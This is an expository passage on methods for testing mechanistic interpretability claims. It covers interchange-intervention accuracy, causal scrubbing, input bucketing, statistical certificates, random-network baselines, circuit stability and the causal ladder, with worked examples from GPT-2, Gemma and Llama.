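On ordinary inputs, gender cancels out. Patching `a` alone from "The woman" into "The man" breaks the cancellation and makes the model produce a plural verb, just as patching along the 45° direction does. Wu, Geiger and colleagues used the same argument against the idea that dormant directions are illusory. In the copied model, the neuron's lack of outgoing weights is a good reason to prefer the simpler description, in which gender has no effect, but trained models seldom have a neuron that is so clearly inert.

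This is the obvious reply to *Parasite Features*, though nobody seems to have published any reply yet. Sutter and colleagues can answer it without defining independence. Any pair of directions that meets the theorem's conditions can pass the test, including pairs that no one would accept as part of an explanation. The results for adding 1 to 9 show the same thing in practice, however one describes the directions.

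## Tests that report where an interpretation holds

A parasite feature can reach an IIA close to 100%. Many alignments in trained models have a middling IIA, which is ambiguous in a different way because the failures may be confined to certain inputs or spread across all of them. Suppose we test one algorithm on two networks, using 100 inputs and patching every input into every other. In the *divided* network, patches always match the algorithm when the base is one of 80 particular inputs and never match for the other 20. In the *noisy* network, every patch has a one-in-five chance of failing, whatever the inputs. Both have an IIA of 80%. In the divided network, the algorithm correctly predicts the result of every patch for 80 of the base inputs, so the obvious next step is to find out what the other 20 have in common. In the noisy network, we can't rely on the algorithm for any input.

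Averaging separately for each base would tell these two networks apart, but it can miss other patterns. For example, the inputs might form two equal groups, with patches that always work within a group but work only 60% of the time between groups. Every input would then average 80%, just as in the noisy network, so the groups would be visible only in the results for individual pairs.

### Causal scrubbing

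*Causal Scrubbing*, a method the AI safety group Redwood Research published in 2022, tests a whole hypothesis at once. It swaps activations wherever the hypothesis implies a swap should make no difference, then measures how much worse the network performs.

Suppose a network takes three numbers. According to the hypothesis, part A checks whether the first number is above 3, part B checks the second, part D computes "A or B", and part C is irrelevant. One scrubbed run goes like this:

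1. Draw a reference input, say (5, 6, 7), for which D should be true.
2. Draw another input for which D should be true, say (1, 9, 2). Here A should be false and B true.
3. To compute D, take A from an input whose first number is at most 3, B from an input whose second number is above 3, and C from any input.
4. Continue towards the inputs. A should depend only on the first number, so give it the other two numbers from a random input. Treat B in the same way.
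5. Finish the run and compare the output with the reference input's label.

Redwood Research tried this on a small transformer that decides whether a string of brackets balances. A score of 100% means the loss is as low as the original network's, and 0% means it is as high as with shuffled labels. The hypothesis specified what three attention heads check. Adding an account of how two of them do this scored 88%, and instead adding one for the third head scored 84%. With both, the score was 72%, and a single run could combine activations from 51 inputs. For induction heads, the simple account scored 35%. The researchers raised this to 86% by revising the account so that the heads could compare three consecutive tokens instead of one and information could flow along more routes.

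A low causal scrubbing score is good evidence that a hypothesis leaves something out. A high score is harder to interpret, because a vague hypothesis allows few swaps. A hypothesis that treats the whole network as one important part allows none, so it scores 100%. Causal scrubbing also checks only swaps that should be harmless, while interchange interventions can also check that changing a variable changes the output as predicted.

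Redwood Research lists several other limitations. The method can't distinguish two features that always occur together in the data, such as ink colour and digit size in the networks that read coloured digits. It can't test a property that only one input has, since there is nothing to swap in. It can also make an incomplete hypothesis look too good. For example, negative name movers lower the right answer's score. If a hypothesis leaves them out, the method scrambles them, and the hypothesis may appear to explain more of the performance than it does.

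Breaking a correlation can also make the scrubbed network perform better for reasons unrelated to the hypothesis. Suppose two parts of a network each add +1 or −1 of interference and always have the same sign. Their sum is +2 or −2, with a variance of 4. Drawing the two parts from different inputs reduces the variance to 2, which may improve performance. Redwood Research suggests letting an adversary add detail to a hypothesis wherever that changes the score most.

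A co-author later wrote that the work's main contribution was its negative results, which led the group to abandon interpretability research within months. They thought few others had adopted the method because it is awkward to implement and makes explanations look bad. A commenter replied that it had worked fairly well on toy models, including networks that do modular arithmetic.

### Grouping inputs by pairwise results

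Causal scrubbing still produces one number for all inputs. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, instead look for the inputs on which an algorithm works:

1. Keep only inputs that the network answers correctly, so that ordinary mistakes don't count against the algorithm.
2. Find an alignment, for example with DAS.
3. Patch every input into every other, and link two inputs if the network matches the algorithm in both directions for every variable. Then look for a large group, or *bucket*, in which at least 98% of pairs have a link.
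4. Train a classifier to predict which bucket a new input belongs to.

Finding the largest bucket exactly is usually impractical, so the search starts from each of the ten best-connected inputs and adds one input at a time. In the divided network above, it should find the 80 good inputs. In the noisy network, a pair works in both directions only 64% of the time, so the largest fully linked group would have about a dozen inputs.

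The fourth step is essential because the search selects inputs on which the algorithm already works. This guarantees a high IIA on the inputs used to form a bucket, so the test is whether the classifier can pick out new inputs on which the algorithm works.

Li and colleagues demonstrate the method on GPT-2 small, which they trained further to compute this from six tokens, `t0` to `t5`:

```
o1 = t2 differs from t4
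o2 = t0 differs from t5
o3 = t1 equals t3
o4 = o1 and o2
o5 = o4 or o3
```

They deliberately began with a hypothesis that contained only the answer, `o5`. DAS found a site in layer 7 with an IIA of about 78%. The inputs there split into two buckets, one with `o4` false and the other with `o4` true. This is what we should expect if the site holds only `o3`:

| `o4` in base | `o4` in source | Network's answer after the patch | Predicted answer | Agreement |
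|---|---|---|---|---|
| false | false | source's `o3` | source's `o3` | 100% |
| true | true | true | true | 100% |
| false | true | source's `o3` | true | 50% |
| true | false | true | source's `o3` | 50% |

If `o1`, `o2` and `o3` are independent and each true half the time, the average is 81%, close to the measured value. The failures all come from pairs that differ in `o4`, so Li and colleagues added `o4` to the hypothesis. DAS located it almost perfectly elsewhere in layer 7 and found a weaker signal for it in layer 5. When they grouped the inputs again at the layer 5 site, they got a bucket in which `o1` was always false, so they split `o4` into `o1` and `o2`.

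They describe this as recovering the hypothesis from scratch, which slightly overstates the result, because one of their classifiers received the truth values of `o1`, `o2` and `o3`. The researchers therefore already had the right terms for describing the buckets. They also conclude that the network uses this formula rather than the equivalent "(`o1` or `o3`) and (`o2` or `o3`)". The near-perfect alignment for `o4` supports the first formula, but searching for the variables in the second would test this more directly.

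In a second experiment, Gemma-2-2B-Instruct read ten sentences such as "John fills a cup with beer" and then had to name the person who filled a given container. The hypothesis was that the model finds the right sentence by its position. Li and colleagues patched the whole layer 15 vector at the last token. Only 24% of pairs had a link, but the good bucket consisted mainly of questions about the first three sentences or the last one. New inputs selected by this rule had an IIA of 90%. A classifier that used sparse autoencoder features raised this to 98%. Earlier researchers had found the same weakness in the middle positions by inspecting results for each position.

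In the third experiment, Li and colleagues trained a subspace in Llama-3.1-8B to transfer the language spoken in a city without changing other facts, such as the country. The subspace had an IIA of only 14.3% on new inputs. Grouping produced one bucket of English-speaking cities and one of Spanish-speaking cities, each with an IIA of about 98%, and a remainder with a very low IIA.

Those two high scores are poor evidence that the subspace represents language. If base and source are both English-speaking cities, the algorithm predicts no change, so a patch that did nothing would score 100%. Li and colleagues also conclude that the subspace does not represent language in general. The position experiment is more convincing because most pairs in its good bucket have different positions, so the patch has to change which sentence the model uses. Reporting IIA separately for pairs where the answer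 should change would show this difference.

Bucketing can therefore expose a missing variable or an algorithm that applies only to some inputs, but not a false match that works on every input. The maps that fit untrained language models would link nearly all pairs and produce one large, apparently perfect bucket. The method also takes a lot of compute, since testing every pair of 512 prompts in both directions requires about 262,000 patched runs. Li and colleagues note that they mostly tested single-variable hypotheses, and that large buckets may be harder to find when several variables interact.

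### Guarantees for an average

Researchers usually test far fewer pairs than that, and may stop when the result looks good. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* shows how to attach a guarantee to an average score under these conditions. The researcher states the distribution of inputs, the distribution of interventions and a score between 0 and 1. The method then gives an interval for the score's true average over those distributions.

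For a number of tests $n$ fixed in advance, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality gives an interval of

$$\hat\theta_n\pm\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where $\hat\theta_n$ is the observed average and $\delta$ the permitted chance of error. With 1,000 tests and $\delta=0.05$, the margin is 4.3 percentage points. The guarantee no longer holds if the researcher keeps checking the result and stops at a favourable moment, because every check is another chance to be wrong. One solution is to divide the 5% among all possible stopping points, allowing $6\delta/(\pi^2n^2)$ for a stop after $n$ tests. These allowances add up to $\delta$. The margin after 1,000 tests grows to 9.5 points, but the researcher can now stop at any time.

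A method based on betting usually needs far fewer patches. To check whether the true IIA could be 90%, an experimenter starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets on each patch at odds that would be fair if the IIA were 90%. If it is, the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 5%, so reaching 20 rules that value out. If every patch agrees with the algorithm and the largest permitted bet earns 5% each time, reaching 20 units takes 62 patches. In the paper's experiments, comparing a network with an identical copy took 64 patches with this method and 889 with the Hoeffding version.

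The researcher may also test suspected failures more often than the stated distribution would. Suppose a suspect kind of patch makes up 10% of that distribution. If 30% of the tests are reserved for that kind and the rest follow the stated distribution, it makes up 37% of the sample. Each test of that kind then gets a weight of 0.10/0.37, or 0.27, and every other test gets a weight of 0.90/0.63, or 1.43. The weighted average still estimates the original quantity. The researcher may use all earlier results to choose the sampling probabilities for the next test, as long as they do so before seeing that test's score.

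This flexibility did not reduce the number of tests needed in the main comparison. Plain random sampling took a median of 88 tests to show that a score was below 70%, while a sampler that learned from past failures took 118. Showing that another score was at least 90% took medians of 1,217 and 3,800 tests, respectively.

The other experiments show how much a certificate depends on the chosen interventions. One compared a network that reads handwritten digits with a smaller version that kept the 256 most variable of the 512 units in one layer. When each kept unit had a 10% chance of having its value replaced with its value from another image, 64 tests were enough to certify at least 90% agreement. With a 50% chance, agreement was 69%.

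In GPT-2's name-completion task, restoring 13 heads in a corrupted run recovered an average of 97% of the logit difference. Certifying at least 90% recovery took 102 tests, and certifying 95% took 357. Restoring only the three name-mover heads also met both thresholds, after 110 and 840 tests. But the recovery score barely reflects the contribution of the heads that detect the repeated name, so the certificate does not show that three heads explain the task.

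This kind of guarantee protects against small samples, selective stopping and mistaking noise for a difference between methods, but not against a badly chosen score or a false alignment, as the paper acknowledges. It also covers only an average, so an algorithm with a certified IIA of 95% could still fail on every input of a type that makes up 4% of the distribution.

### Untrained baselines and repeated searches

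An interval around 90% also doesn't show whether 90% is impressive. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 neuroscience experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Standard analyses found brain regions that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs, because they did not correct for the number of regions tested. The same error is easy to make with patching. Testing all 144 heads of GPT-2 small at the 5% level would produce about seven false discoveries if no head mattered.

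Correcting for many comparisons would not remove every such artefact, so the paper recommends running the whole analysis again on networks with random weights. If $T$ is the score from the trained network and $T_1,\ldots,T_B$ are the scores from $B$ randomised ones, the p-value is

$$\hat p=\frac{1+\#\{b:T_b\ge T\}}{B+1}.$$

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048. The paper demonstrates the test on probes. In BERT, probes for the sentiment of film reviews beat random guessing at every layer, but their results were not statistically distinguishable from those of 100 randomised networks at any layer. Probes for parts of speech passed the test only at the middle layers.

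The choice of baseline determines what the test can show. The baseline for Pythia-160M kept the trained token vectors and randomised only the later layers. Probes on the token vectors explained about 45% of the variance in places' coordinates, and probes after the random layers still explained about 38%. Probes on the trained model's last layers did significantly better than this baseline, so the test isolates what those layers add.

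For DAS or a more flexible map, the equivalent is to repeat the entire search on random networks. This would show that perfect name-completion scores are possible even in untrained Pythia models. It would probably miss the false carry in Llama, because a random network can't add and would score badly. A much better control for that case is to train the same map to make a carry change the answer by 7. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) had earlier developed tests for whether a circuit preserves the model's behaviour, whether the behaviour is localised in the circuit, and whether the circuit is minimal, and applied them to six published circuits.

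Another check is to repeat the search on the same trained network with slightly different data or settings. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured the exact effect of individual connections in GPT-2 small. Across prompts for the same task, the standard deviation of a connection's effect was often about half its mean. When they estimated the effects with a common approximation that uses gradients instead of patching each connection, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

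They then searched for circuits in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, using methods based on that approximation. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections they share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. For example, two circuits of 20 connections that share 14 have an overlap of 14/26, or 0.54. The average overlap was 0.561 across 100 random resamples of the same prompts, 0.799 when they paraphrased the prompts, and 0.790 when they generated new sets of prompts.

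Changing the settings could make a much larger difference. On name completion in one Llama model, one circuit had an overlap of only 0.071 with the most typical circuit, or one shared connection out of 14. Both circuits disagreed with the full model on most prompts, which makes the low overlap less damaging. A fairer example is the task of choosing a later year, where two circuits had an overlap of 0.086 although each disagreed with the full model on only about 20% of prompts.

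Méloux and colleagues tentatively propose calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap across 100 resamples is at least 0.8. They point out that their measure treats all connections equally, so it could miss a stable core among weaker connections that change between resamples. Instability doesn't prove that several circuits are equally valid, because some of it may come from noisy estimates. A stable result can still be wrong, since a biased method may find the same false circuit every time.

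### Matching a claim to its evidence

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, argue that many problems arise because researchers ask one question and answer another. They use Judea Pearl's *causal ladder*, which separates questions about association, intervention and counterfactuals. Their example is a model that refuses harmful requests:

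| Question | Claim the evidence supports | Claim it does not support |
|---|---|---|
| Association: do some activations predict refusal? | A probe can read refusal from this layer | This layer computes refusal |
| Intervention: does changing them alter how often the model refuses? | This change affects refusal on the tested prompts | This is the refusal mechanism, or it will work on new attacks |
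| Counterfactual: would changing them have made the model refuse this particular prompt? | The change would have worked in this run | The same change works on other prompts |

An activation patch that changes the average output supports a claim about the effect of that intervention. Calling the patched component "the mechanism" also implies that the behaviour depends on it and that no other component could do the same job. Joshi and colleagues recommend testing both restoration and corruption, as Heimersheim and Nanda do, and treating uniqueness as a separate claim.

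In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, about half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. The researchers judged a claim's strength partly by verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which some authors may use loosely. The figure therefore measures how often readers could overinterpret the wording, and doesn't show that half the findings are false.

The ladder also fits neural networks somewhat awkwardly. A researcher can rerun the same prompt with one activation changed and observe exactly what would have happened, although Joshi and colleagues describe counterfactual claims as largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. It is harder to choose a meaningful change and to know whether the result extends to other prompts.

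They advise stating the quantity measured, the interventions allowed and the explanations that remain possible. For the position experiment in Gemma, a suitable claim would be that, for prompts in this format, copying the layer 15 vector at the last token usually transfers the position of the sentence in question if that position is one of the first three or the last. This leaves open how the model retrieves names from the middle sentences, and whether the vector holds a position or something that varies with it.
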